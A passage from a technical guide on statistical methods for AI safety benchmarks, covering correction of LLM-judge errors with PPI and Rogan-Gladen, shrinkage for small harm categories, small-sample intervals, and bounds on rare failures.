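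A random sample of 100 responses contains about 95 safe and 5 harmful ones, which is close to the best split anyway. An even split would also be hard to obtain, since finding 50 harmful responses at a 5% rate takes about 1,000 human labels. A random sample gives the evaluator two further options, however. One is to ignore the judge and report the human labels alone. The other is PPI++, a refinement of PPI that gives the judge's labels a weight $\lambda$:

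$$\hat\theta_{PPI++} = \bar Y_{cal} + \lambda\,(\hat p - \hat p_{cal})$$

The first term is the rate according to the human labels, and $\hat p_{cal}$ is the judge's rate on the same responses. A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI and a weight of 0 gives the human labels alone. This table shows the root mean squared error in points, for 500 responses that only the judge has labelled plus a random calibration sample:

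| Estimator | 95% specificity, 50 human labels | 95% specificity, 100 human labels | 95% specificity, 200 human labels | 98% specificity, 100 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| PPI | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Human labels alone | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

At 95% specificity, both ordinary corrections are worse than discarding the judge's labels. At 98% specificity and 100 labels, both are slightly worse than the raw rate. PPI++ is best in every column, although the table slightly overstates its performance because a real evaluator has to estimate the weight from the same few labels.

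Assuming unlimited judged responses, Lee and colleagues find that their correction has a lower variance than the same number of human labels used alone only if the judge is accurate enough. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% at a true rate of 50%, and about 96% at a true rate of 5%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier comparison task.

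The company's specification, in which people check every flagged response and a random 100 of the rest, uses labels more efficiently than a random sample does. Let $a$ be the share of flagged responses that people confirm as harmful and $b$ the share of unflagged ones that they find to be harmful. The estimator is then

$$\hat\theta = \hat p\,a + (1-\hat p)\,b$$

With the original 98% specificity, the judge flags about 32 of the 500 responses, so people label about 132 per model. The standard error is about 1.15 points, close to the 0.97 of a perfect judge, and a random sample would need about 360 human labels to match it. The weak point is the estimate of $b$, because each harmful response found among the 100 unflagged ones adds almost a full point to the rate. Those 100 contain no harmful response 59% of the time, so finding none doesn't show that the judge caught them all.

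### Which correction to prefer

Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction for any imperfect judge that does better than guessing, provided both samples are large and the calibration responses are a random sample of those under test. With the best weight, PPI++ does at least as well as PPI, and for binary labels no standard estimator has lower variance than PPI++ in large samples.

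Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction because calibration samples are often not random. The judge's average error depends on the mix of harmful and safe responses, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose the evaluator with the 95%-specificity judge calibrates on an older model whose true rate is 20%. The judge overstates that model's rate by only 2 points, so PPI would lower the new model's estimate from 9.25% to 7.25%, although its true rate is 5%. With a calibration sample of half harmful and half safe responses, PPI would raise the estimate to 11.75%. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives 5% on average in both cases if the samples are large. Chen and colleagues leave such differences between the calibration sample and the new model's responses for future work.

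The two papers' experiments reflect these different concerns, but both measure *coverage*, the share of repeated trials in which an interval contains the true value. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 test responses and 200 calibration labels split equally between the classes. They ran 10,000 trials at each of 21 true rates. The corrected 95% intervals had coverage close to 95%, while intervals around the raw rate had almost no coverage except at a few true rates where the judge's errors cancelled out.

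Chen and colleagues simulated 2,000 responses, with human labels on a random 1%, 5% or 10% of them, and judges with error rates of 20% to 40%. Every correction method gave confidence intervals with coverage near or above the intended 90%, but their widths differed greatly. With the worst judge, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

Both teams also used votes from Chatbot Arena, with 10% of the comparisons as the calibration sample. For six older models, Lee and colleagues' 95% intervals had 95–99% coverage and were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Chen and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4 with three rivals, and their 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen and 27 to 30 with PPI++. Rogan-Gladen divides by $J$, which was as low as 0.14 for their judges on these close contests, so it multiplied the noise by up to about seven.

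PPI++ didn't clearly gain anything from the judge in that test either. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 human labels, and the standard formula gives an interval about 23 to 26 points wide from those labels alone. Chen and colleagues didn't include human labels alone among the methods they compared.

The disagreement is mostly about how an evaluator gets human labels. If people can label a random sample of each model's responses, PPI++ or the company's design is the better choice. If the available human labels are all for other models' responses or a specially built set, only the Rogan-Gladen correction could be unbiased. It still requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same on the new responses as on the labeled ones, which may not be true if the labeled ones came from an older model whose harmful answers were more blatant.

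### Rankings under equal and unequal judge errors

If the judge has the same error rates on all twelve models, the raw rates put them in the right order apart from sampling noise. A shared Rogan-Gladen correction can't improve that order. It subtracts the same amount from every raw rate and divides by the same number, so the difference between two corrected rates is

$$\hat\theta_A - \hat\theta_B = \frac{\hat p_A - \hat p_B}{\hat J}$$

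The correction makes the gaps between scores the right size without changing the ranking. Gap size matters for a rule such as the company's 3-point margin.

Separate corrections for each model can change the ranking, for better or worse. Lee and colleagues tried to recover the order of their six Chatbot Arena models from 100 random splits of the data:

| Judge | Share of comparisons with human labels | Correct full ranking, raw rates | Correct full ranking, corrected rates |
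|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw rates already ranked the models well, so correcting them with few labels mainly added noise. With four times as many labels, the correction helped. (The raw ranking did worse in the last row because fewer comparisons were left for the test.)

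Sharing one correction when the error rates differ can be worse than not correcting at all. Fiedler derives the bias when an evaluator applies model B's error rates to model A:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\theta_A(q_{1,A}-q_{1,B}) - (1-\theta_A)(q_{0,A}-q_{0,B})}{J_B}$$

At a true rate of 5%, the specificity difference has 19 times the weight of the sensitivity difference. In the earlier example, both models had a true rate of 5%, but the judge's specificity was 96% on A and 98% on B, which created a false gap of 1.9 points between the raw rates. Correcting both rates with B's error rates gives 7.2% for A and 5.0% for B, which increases the false gap to 2.2 points.

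Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, where the true accuracy is known. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, assessed the reasoning of two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, without seeing their final answers. One-third of the questions served for calibration. The table shows Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points:

| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw | Rogan-Gladen, shared | PPI++, separate for each model |
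|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

In biology, Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but 74.6% of Gemma 3's. The shared correction applied Qwen's error rates to both models. This more than doubled the error in the estimated lead, and the 95% interval lay entirely below zero. PPI++ got the direction of the lead right but overstated its size. The study split the questions at random only once, so an unusual set of questions in the third used for calibration may explain some of the overstatement.

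Fiedler advises reporting $J$ for each model and the difference in $J$ between models, each with an interval, before using a shared correction. If the interval for the difference includes zero, that is only weak evidence that sharing is safe. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a confident lead for the wrong model. On a safety benchmark, an evaluator would need about 1,100 human-labelled safe responses from each model to reliably detect a difference in specificity between 98% and 96%. An evaluator who can't label that many should label some responses from every model and correct each model's score separately.

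### Variation between judges and grading instructions

Many evaluators have no human labels and simply pick a judge and write its instructions. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Solomon Messing treats those choices as sources of noise and calls the combined result *total evaluation error*. In simplified form, the variance of a score is

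$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V} + \text{interactions}$$

for $N$ items, $M$ judges and $V$ wordings of the instructions. The usual standard error contains only the variation between items. In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, it was 53–70% smaller than the full one, so the full error was about two to three times as large.

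More items make the problem worse because they shrink the reported interval without reducing the variation between judges. For example, if equally defensible judges give a model scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, the usual 95% interval around one judge's score contains the average over all such judges about 65% of the time with 500 prompts, but only 26% of the time with 5,000. On Chatbot Arena data, Messing found reasonable coverage at 100 comparisons but only 78% at 2,000. Messing measured coverage against the average over three judges and five wordings, so the result concerns consistency between judges and doesn't show that any of them agreed with people.

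On 141 AILuminate items, the choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular items, and 12.4% from wordings that affected the judges differently. Wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%. A wording that makes one judge stricter and another more lenient can change each judge's scores substantially while barely changing the average. This could explain why DeepSeek V3's measured rate varied so much when researchers reworded the grading instructions for a single judge model.

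Messing projected that three judges with three wordings each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A far larger design, at 120 times the cost, would cut it by only another 5%. Averaging over judges and wordings also makes it harder for developers to exploit the noise by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best result. It can't remove a mistake that all the judges share, and finding such a mistake would take human labels.

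### Evaluators in red-teaming tools

Changing the evaluator can have larger effects when the original one relies on keywords. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, an open-source tool that sends attacks to a model and reports how many succeed. Most of its evaluators look for fixed patterns in the response, such as refusal phrases. The researchers ran 25 categories of attack on three models, then regraded the responses with Grok 4.1. Garak's and Grok's labels differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of responses in six.

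They used GPT-5.2 as a verifier to find out which evaluator was right. In the 22 unstable categories, Garak's own evaluators matched its verdicts 72% of the time and Grok 4.1 matched them 89% of the time. These percentages measure agreement with another language model, which may make some of the same mistakes as Grok. On a sample of 200 responses, the verifier matched the first author's labels 93% of the time, with ten false alarms and four misses. The PPI formula therefore gives an estimate that the verifier overstated the success rate by 3 points, with a standard error of about 1.9.

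Erez and colleagues also report that attack success rates can vary by up to ±33 percentage points depending on the evaluator. They compute this range from the share of responses on which Grok 4.1 and the verifier disagree, as if every disagreement went in the same direction. Disagreements in opposite directions would cancel, so the actual change in a success rate may be much smaller.

Their results also weaken the case for using several judges. A majority vote of Grok 4.1, GPT-4o and Phi-4 agreed with the verifier 88.1% of the time, slightly less than Grok 4.1 alone, because the two weaker judges could outvote the best one. Agreement was highest, at 89.9%, when Grok 4.1 replaced 17 of the Garak evaluators rather than all of them, because Garak's simple patterns worked better for a few attacks.

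### Estimating the score and the judge's errors together

The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* proposes fitting one statistical model to all the labels, human and automated. The method is a Bayesian generalised linear model, which predicts a label from a weighted sum of factors and gives a range of plausible values for each weight. On the illustrative benchmark, the log-odds of a harmful label could be

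$$\beta_0 + \beta_{\text{model}} + \beta_{\text{grader}} + \beta_{\text{model} \times \text{grader}}$$

The grader term measures how much more often the judge labels responses harmful than a person does, and the last term measures whether that difference varies between models. Evaluators can add terms for other suspected biases, such as a bias toward long responses or toward models from the judge's own family. They can also use the same approach for ratings on a scale or counts of mistakes.

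The last term is easy to misread when harm rates are low. The original judge, with 98% specificity, turned true rates of 3% and 8% into 4.6% and 9.0%. Its errors raise the odds of a harmful label by 57% for the first model and 14% for the second, so the fitted model would show the judge treating the two models differently even though its error rates are the same for both. To distinguish this from a real difference in error rates, the evaluator can estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, using responses that people have also labelled.

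## Estimating rates for categories with few prompts

A model can handle most hazards safely but one badly, so evaluators often want a rate for each category. In the running example, each category has only 50 prompts. If a category's true rate is 5%, the model gives an average of 2.5 harmful responses, and the estimated rate has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points, compared with 0.97 for the whole benchmark. Even if all ten categories had a true rate of 5% and the judge made no mistakes, at least one category would score 10% or more in two-thirds of runs, and at least one would score 0% in more than half.

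### Raw rates, full pooling and partial pooling

The evaluator can report each category's *raw rate*, which is unbiased but noisy. *Full pooling* gives every category the benchmark's overall rate, which is steady but hides differences between categories. *Partial pooling*, or *shrinkage*, moves each raw rate partway towards the overall rate.

Let the categories' true rates $\theta_j$ have mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$. The raw rate $y_j$ has a sampling variance of $v/n$, where $n$ is the number of prompts in the category and $v$ is the variance of one score, 0.0475 in the illustration. The partially pooled estimate is

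$$\hat\theta_j = \mu + w\,(y_j - \mu)$$

Sampling noise contributes $w^2 v/n$ to its mean squared error, and the pull towards the average contributes $(1-w)^2\tau^2$. The sum is smallest at

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + v/n}$$

which is the between-category variance divided by itself plus the sampling variance. The mean squared error is then $w\,v/n$.

If the true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, the typical (root mean squared) errors in points are:

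| Prompts per category | Weight on the raw rate | Raw rate | Full pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 6.89 | 3.00 | 2.75 |
| 50 | 0.49 | 3.08 | 3.00 | 2.15 |
| 200 | 0.79 | 1.54 | 3.00 | 1.37 |
| 500 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 3.00 | 0.93 |

Shrinkage cuts the error from 3.1 to about 2.2 points at 50 prompts but barely reduces it at 500. The weight also equals $n/(n + v/\tau^2)$, and $v/\tau^2$ is about 53 here, so shrinkage has the same effect as adding 53 imaginary prompts, each scoring the overall average, to every category. These roughly double a sample of 50 but add only about 11% to a sample of 500.

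The table is calculated as if the evaluator knew the overall average and the spread between categories. Estimating the average from the ten categories raises the error at 50 prompts from 2.15 to 2.26 points. The spread is harder to estimate. The usual method subtracts the sampling variance from the observed variance of the raw rates, and with ten categories of 50 prompts the result is zero or negative about 13% of the time. In those cases the formula pools the categories fully, even though they differ. It is also safer to compute the sampling variance $v$ from the overall rate than from each category's own rate, because a category with no harmful responses would otherwise have an estimated variance of zero, and its raw rate of 0% would get full weight.

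The same weight appears in the Fay–Herriot model of 1979, which survey statisticians use for areas with few respondents. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) apply it to AI systems in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*. They first estimate each category's rate from a sample of graded outcomes, using an estimator like PPI++, and then shrink the estimates. They tested this on a benchmark and on human-graded traffic from a deployed agent. They knew every outcome in both, so they could compare the estimates with the true rates. Shrinkage gave more accurate estimates than using each category's data alone in both tests, and the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

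### When shrinkage hides a dangerous category

The gain is an average over categories, and the estimate for the category that matters most for safety may get worse. Suppose nine categories have a true rate of 4% and the tenth has 14%. The mean is still 5% and the standard deviation 3 points, so the weight at 50 prompts is 0.49 as before.

| Category | True rate | Shrunk rate, on average | Error of the raw rate, in points | Error of the shrunk rate, in points |
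|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine | 4% | 4.5% | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| The tenth | 14% | 9.4% | 4.9 | 5.2 |

The shrunk rate is slightly less accurate for the dangerous category, and its errors are mostly underestimates. If the company investigates any category with an estimated rate above 10%, it investigates the dangerous category in 72% of runs using the raw rate, but in only 40% using the shrunk rate. But the raw rate also leads it to investigate at least one of the nine ordinary categories in 12% of runs, compared with fewer than 1% for the shrunk rate.

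An evaluator could reproduce the raw rate's decisions by lowering the limit for the shrunk rate to 7.4%. When categories have equal numbers of prompts, shrinkage doesn't change their order, so the problem comes from applying a limit set for raw rates to shrunk rates. When the numbers differ, the order can also change, because shrinkage moves the rates of small categories further towards the average.

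The simplest reply to the objection is to report both figures. From "Seven of 50 responses were harmful, a raw rate of 14% and a shrunk rate of 9.4%," a reader can see that the category looks bad and that part of its score may be bad luck. The evaluator can also see where to add prompts. With 500 prompts in that category, the raw rate would have a weight of 0.90, and the amount of shrinkage would hardly matter.

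Another reply is to change the *prior*, the distribution that the evaluator assumes for the true rates. A heavy-tailed prior, such as Student's t-distribution, allows for an occasional extreme category and pulls it less. The following table compares a Beta prior with a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, both with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 3 points, for a category of 50 prompts:

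| Raw rate | Estimate with the Beta prior | Estimate with the heavy-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 9.4% | 8.2% |
| 20% | 12.4% | 12.3% |
| 30% | 17.3% | 23% |

The most extreme category is the only one whose estimate the heavy-tailed prior shrinks less than the Beta prior does. For a category at 14%, it shrinks the estimate more, because a heavy-tailed distribution with the same standard deviation also puts more categories near the average. With only 50 prompts, using the heavy-tailed prior is therefore a weaker reply than it seems.

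The evaluator can also model known differences between categories. Kawano and colleagues shrink each category towards a prediction based on its characteristics instead of towards the overall average. If earlier models did badly on cyberattack requests and the prediction for that category is 12%, an observed 14% can't shrink below 12%. They also use *taxonomies*, which place categories inside broader groups. In one example, 34 task types are nested in five benchmarks, so the estimate for a task type can use data from its own benchmark as well as from the whole set. Modelling differences works only if the evaluator has good reason to expect them. A new weakness that no earlier model had will still look like noise.

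### Generalised linear mixed models

A *generalised linear mixed model* (GLMM) applies partial pooling to models, categories and prompts at once. For the running example, it takes these steps:

1. Treat each 0/1 label as the toss of a biased coin, with its own probability $p$ of a harmful response.
2. Convert $p$ to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can take any value, so that adding effects together never produces a probability below 0 or above 1.
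3. Write the log-odds as a sum of effects:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta_{\text{model}} + c_{\text{category}} + u_{\text{model} \times \text{category}} + r_{\text{prompt}}$$

4. Decide which effects are *fixed* and which are *random*. The fit estimates a fixed effect from its own data, with no pull towards the others. It treats random effects as draws from a common distribution, usually a normal one, and estimates how widely they vary. Random effects are the ones that shrink.
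5. Fit all the effects together, then convert the result back into harmful-response rates.

The last step requires averaging the rate over prompts. If a category's mean log-odds are −4 and its prompts vary with a standard deviation of 2, the median prompt has a harmful-response rate of 1.8%, but the average rate is about 6.8% because a few dangerous prompts account for most of the harmful responses. An evaluator who converts −4 directly to a rate would understate the category's average by nearly three-quarters.

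*Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) fitted a GLMM to several models' answers to yes/no questions about 200 papers, with a fixed effect for each model and each question and a random effect for each paper. On safety tests, *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used the same prompts across several test conditions and runs, so it gave each prompt a random effect, which, like a clustered standard error, accounts for correlation between results from the same prompt.

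### Tests of hierarchical models

NIST's report AI 800-3, by Keller and colleagues, compared generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs) with ordinary averages in simulations and on results from 22 AI models. The AI models were tested on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual knowledge). The two methods gave similar estimates of accuracy on a broader population of questions, but the GLMM's intervals were narrower. Keller and colleagues note that this result depends on the GLMM being well specified, and that a GLMM needs more assumptions than an average does.

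The GLMM also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated runs of the same question. The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table task, they were more consistent when they repeated a question but varied more from question to question than on the fallacy task. On a safety benchmark, the same breakdown could distinguish a category where a few requests nearly always succeed from one where every request succeeds occasionally.

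*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a Bayesian version with software. Its first example has 1,257 coding and 6,768 reasoning questions for one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The hierarchical model gave 47% for coding (95% interval 44–49%) and 84% for reasoning (83–85%). Ordinary 95% intervals would be 44–50% and 83–85%, so the hierarchical model made almost no difference. The formula for the weight predicts this, because each domain had more than 1,000 questions. The paper calls the conventional error bars too narrow, but it shows one standard error for those bars and 95% intervals for its own.

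Their second example compared the same model with GPT-4o on four benchmarks and reached the same conclusions as ordinary t-tests. The third is closer to the conditions that call for shrinkage. They ran four models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task and 11,650 results in total. On most tasks, a model succeeded either every time or never. A Beta-Binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, predicted the data better than a binomial one. None of the three examples tests whether the intervals contain a known true value, so they show how to use the method more than how well it works.

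Luettgau and colleagues also propose concluding that two models perform equally when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. That rule is risky for categories with few prompts. If one model's interval is 1–14% and the other's is 4–6%, the rule treats them as equal, but the first model's rate could be more than twice the second's.

A 2026 study, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared four methods on question-answering benchmarks and an agentic one: simple confidence intervals, a bootstrap that redraws single items, a cluster bootstrap that redraws whole groups, and hierarchical Bayesian models. The first two ignore how the data is grouped, and the study found that such methods gave biased estimates and could produce false differences between models. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the grouping, but its estimates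 shifted substantially with the amount of data. On the agentic benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of how much reasoning effort helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

However, stability is weaker evidence than accuracy that an estimator works well, because shrinkage makes estimates stable by design. An estimator that gave every category the same rate would be even more stable.

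### When the model does worse than a simple average

Suppose the evaluator assumes a between-category variance of $\tau_a^2$ when the true one is $\tau^2$. Putting the resulting weight into the mean squared error shows that shrinkage is worse than the raw rates when

$$\tau^2 > 2\tau_a^2 + \frac{v}{n}$$

In the illustration, an evaluator who has 50 prompts per category and assumes a standard deviation of 3 points gets worse estimates than the raw rates only if the true standard deviation is above 5.2 points. Moderate mistakes about the spread therefore add little error on average, although they can add a lot in a single category.

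Software settings can cause larger mistakes. In the first *HiBayES* example, the prior puts 95% of its weight on a spread between domains below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, which is about 0.9 percentage points at a harmful-response rate of 5%. Ten categories of 50 prompts each contain too little data to overturn this prior, so a category with a raw rate of 14% would get an estimate below 6%. The prior did no visible harm in an example with thousands of questions, but an evaluator should not use it on a small safety benchmark without checking what it implies.

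Leaving out the model-by-category effect is worse, because more data doesn't fix the resulting error. Suppose eleven models have a rate of 4% in every category, and the twelfth has 4% in nine categories and 14% in the tenth. A GLMM with only a model effect and a category effect assumes that every model has the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses. It would estimate about 6% for the twelfth model in the tenth category however many prompts the evaluator ran, whereas the raw rate would approach 14% as the number of prompts grew.

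With that effect included, the damage shrinks as data accumulates. Kawano and colleagues note that a wrong assumption about how categories are related reduces precision mainly in small categories, since large ones rely on their own data. They also warn that the way evaluators choose responses to label can bias the estimates. In a simulation with 63 groups of conversations, they sampled user-rejected responses at about twice the rate of others, then analysed the result as if it were a random sample. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. People often label responses that someone has already flagged, and pooling categories can't correct the resulting bias.

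### Intervals for small samples

A category rate also needs an interval. The usual one comes from the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent scores are approximately normal. It takes the raw rate $\hat p$ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With few harmful responses, the estimated standard error is unreliable, and with none it is zero. The *Wilson interval* avoids the problem by computing the standard error from each candidate rate $\theta$ instead of from the observed one. It contains every $\theta$ that satisfies

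$$|\hat p - \theta| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}}$$

A simple Bayesian interval starts from a uniform prior. After $k$ harmful responses, it takes the middle 95% of a Beta$(1+k,\,1+n-k)$ distribution. For a category of 50 prompts:

| Harmful responses | Normal approximation | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (4%) | −1.4% to 9.4% | 1.1% to 13.5% | 1.2% to 13.5% |
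| 7 (14%) | 4.4% to 23.6% | 7.0% to 26.2% | 7.0% to 26.3% |

The normal interval includes impossible negative rates, and its upper end is too low, which can make a model look safer than it is. When the true rate is 5%, the normal interval contains it in 92% of runs, and the other two intervals contain it in 96%. When the true rate is 2%, those figures fall to 64% and 92%. The choice of interval matters much less for the whole benchmark of 500 prompts, where 25 harmful responses give a normal interval of 3.1–6.9% and a Wilson interval of 3.4–7.3%.

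Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using the normal approximation for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 datasets of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 items) for each accuracy, and measured how often each type of interval contained the true value (its coverage). At 100 items, the 95% normal intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of their target coverage, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to it even at the smallest sizes. When items came in related groups, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every size.

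This design favours the Bayesian intervals, because the simulation drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the intervals assume. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions and found that the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal ones. The normal approximation is least accurate when rates are close to zero, as they are on safety benchmarks, so averaging over all accuracies understates the problem there. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the approximation works when its assumptions hold, but say there is no fixed sample size above which it becomes safe.

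*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) is the closest thing to a published reply, and it simulates samples of 15 to 100 items. Arawjo also recommends Wilson intervals for a single rate and advises against the bootstrap, but disagrees about how to compare two models on the same items. For that comparison, an interval published by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage and fewer false alarms than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues, and ran much faster. Arawjo reports that the Bayesian method performs worse above about 125 items.

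The Bonett–Price interval is a normal approximation with a small adjustment. Before computing the difference, it adds one imaginary prompt on which only the first model fails and one on which only the second does. Suppose that in a category of 50 prompts, the first model gives a harmful response to four prompts that the second handles safely, and the reverse never happens. The unadjusted interval for the 8-point difference runs from 0.5 to 15.5 points, which suggests that the first model fails more often. The Bonett–Price interval runs from −1.3 to 16.7 points. Because it includes zero, it doesn't establish which model fails more often.

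## Measuring failures too rare to appear in the sample

Suppose two of the twelve models are much safer than the rest, with true harmful-response rates of 0.1% and 0.01%. On 500 prompts, the 0.1% model gives no harmful responses in 61% of runs, and the 0.01% model gives none in 95%. In most runs both score zero, although one gives harmful responses ten times as often as the other. Even if only one model scores zero, the other needs at least six harmful responses on the same prompts for an exact paired test to show a significant difference at the usual 5% level.

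Failures this rare still matter once many people use a model. At a failure rate of 0.01%, a service that receives a million harmful requests a day gives about 100 harmful responses a day.

### What a score of zero rules out

The normal interval has no width when there are no failures, so the evaluator needs an exact bound. A model with true rate $p$ gives no harmful responses to $n$ independent prompts with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

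$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call it the *rule of three*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in 1983. Zero failures in 500 prompts give an upper bound of 0.6%, and zero in 5,000 give 0.06%. Zero failures in a category of 50 prompts give 5.8%, so a category with a perfect score could still have the 5% failure rate from the original illustration.

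The bound depends only on the number of prompts, so every model that scores zero on the same benchmark gets the same bound. The bound therefore can't be used to rank those models.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on evaluation protocols, shows how to report a result when no failures are observed. Its test produced no false positives among 20 components, but the paper reports an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-positive rate and compares it with a tolerance of 20% fixed in advance. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) applies the same reasoning to counts above zero. It recommends that developers publish how many times they repeated a training recipe and how many of the resulting models failed. For three failures in 59 runs, an observed rate of 5%, the paper gives an upper bound of 11% at 90% confidence. A reader who prefers 95% confidence can use the two counts to calculate a bound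 of 12.6%.

### False certification

A rule that clears every model with no harmful responses in a test will sometimes clear a dangerous model by luck. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this *false certification*. Its probability is $(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the model's true rate of harmful responses and $n$ is the number of prompts. At a true rate of 0.1%, a model has a 73% chance of a perfect score on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, more than in any of the eight benchmarks Kaur examined.

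| True rate | Chance of zero failures in 500 prompts | Prompts that bring this chance below 5% | Prompts for a tenfold shift in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 61% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The last column answers a different question. The chance that a dangerous model passes isn't the chance that a model which passed is dangerous, which also depends on what the evaluator believed beforehand. Kaur therefore compares two hypotheses, that the true rate is $p$ and that it is some fraction $r$ of $p$. A score of zero multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

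$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n$$

If $r$ is one half and an evaluator initially considers the two rates equally likely, a perfect score on a 520-prompt benchmark lowers the probability that the higher rate is the true one to 7% when the rates are 1% and 0.5%. When the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the probability falls only to 44%.

Kaur's impossibility theorem solves this formula for $p$. Let $\tau$ be the factor that the evaluator wants $\Lambda_0$ to reach and $N_{\max}$ the largest number of independent prompts that anyone could afford. No affordable benchmark can reach $\tau$ with a score of zero if the rate is below

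$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N_{\max}(1-r)}$$

With $r$ at one half, 100,000 prompts cannot even halve the odds for rates below about 0.0014%, or one in 70,000. The value of $\tau$ should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. An evaluator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay needs a $\tau$ of 0.01. Reaching that threshold at a rate of 0.1% takes 9,204 prompts.

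Kaur also concludes that, above the boundary, a score of zero on a modest benchmark is real evidence of safety, and that critics who call such benchmarks worthless go too far. Even one harmful response in 520 favours a rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1% by about seven to one, because a 1% rate would produce five such responses on average.

The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, so any dispute is about the inputs. The boundary falls by half if the safe alternative is a rate near zero instead of half of $p$, and tenfold if an evaluator can run a million prompts. Even with either change, a benchmark of 500 prompts is too small to measure failures this rare.

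### When the scoring rule or the prompts break the calculation

The theorem applies to one scoring rule at a time. If the evaluator starts counting partial answers as failures, the rate being measured rises, perhaps above the boundary, and observing no failures becomes stronger evidence about that rate. The bound on fully harmful responses doesn't tighten, however. If 500 prompts produce no partial or full answers, the upper bound is 0.6% under both rules. To reduce that bound for full answers, the evaluator needs to know what share of all partial and full answers are fully harmful.

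The calculation also assumes a perfect judge. If the judge catches only half of the harmful responses, zero flags in 500 are compatible with a true rate as high as 1.2%. A judge with 98% specificity wrongly flags about ten of every 500 safe responses, so even a perfectly safe model would almost never score zero. At rates this low, people have to check every flagged response.

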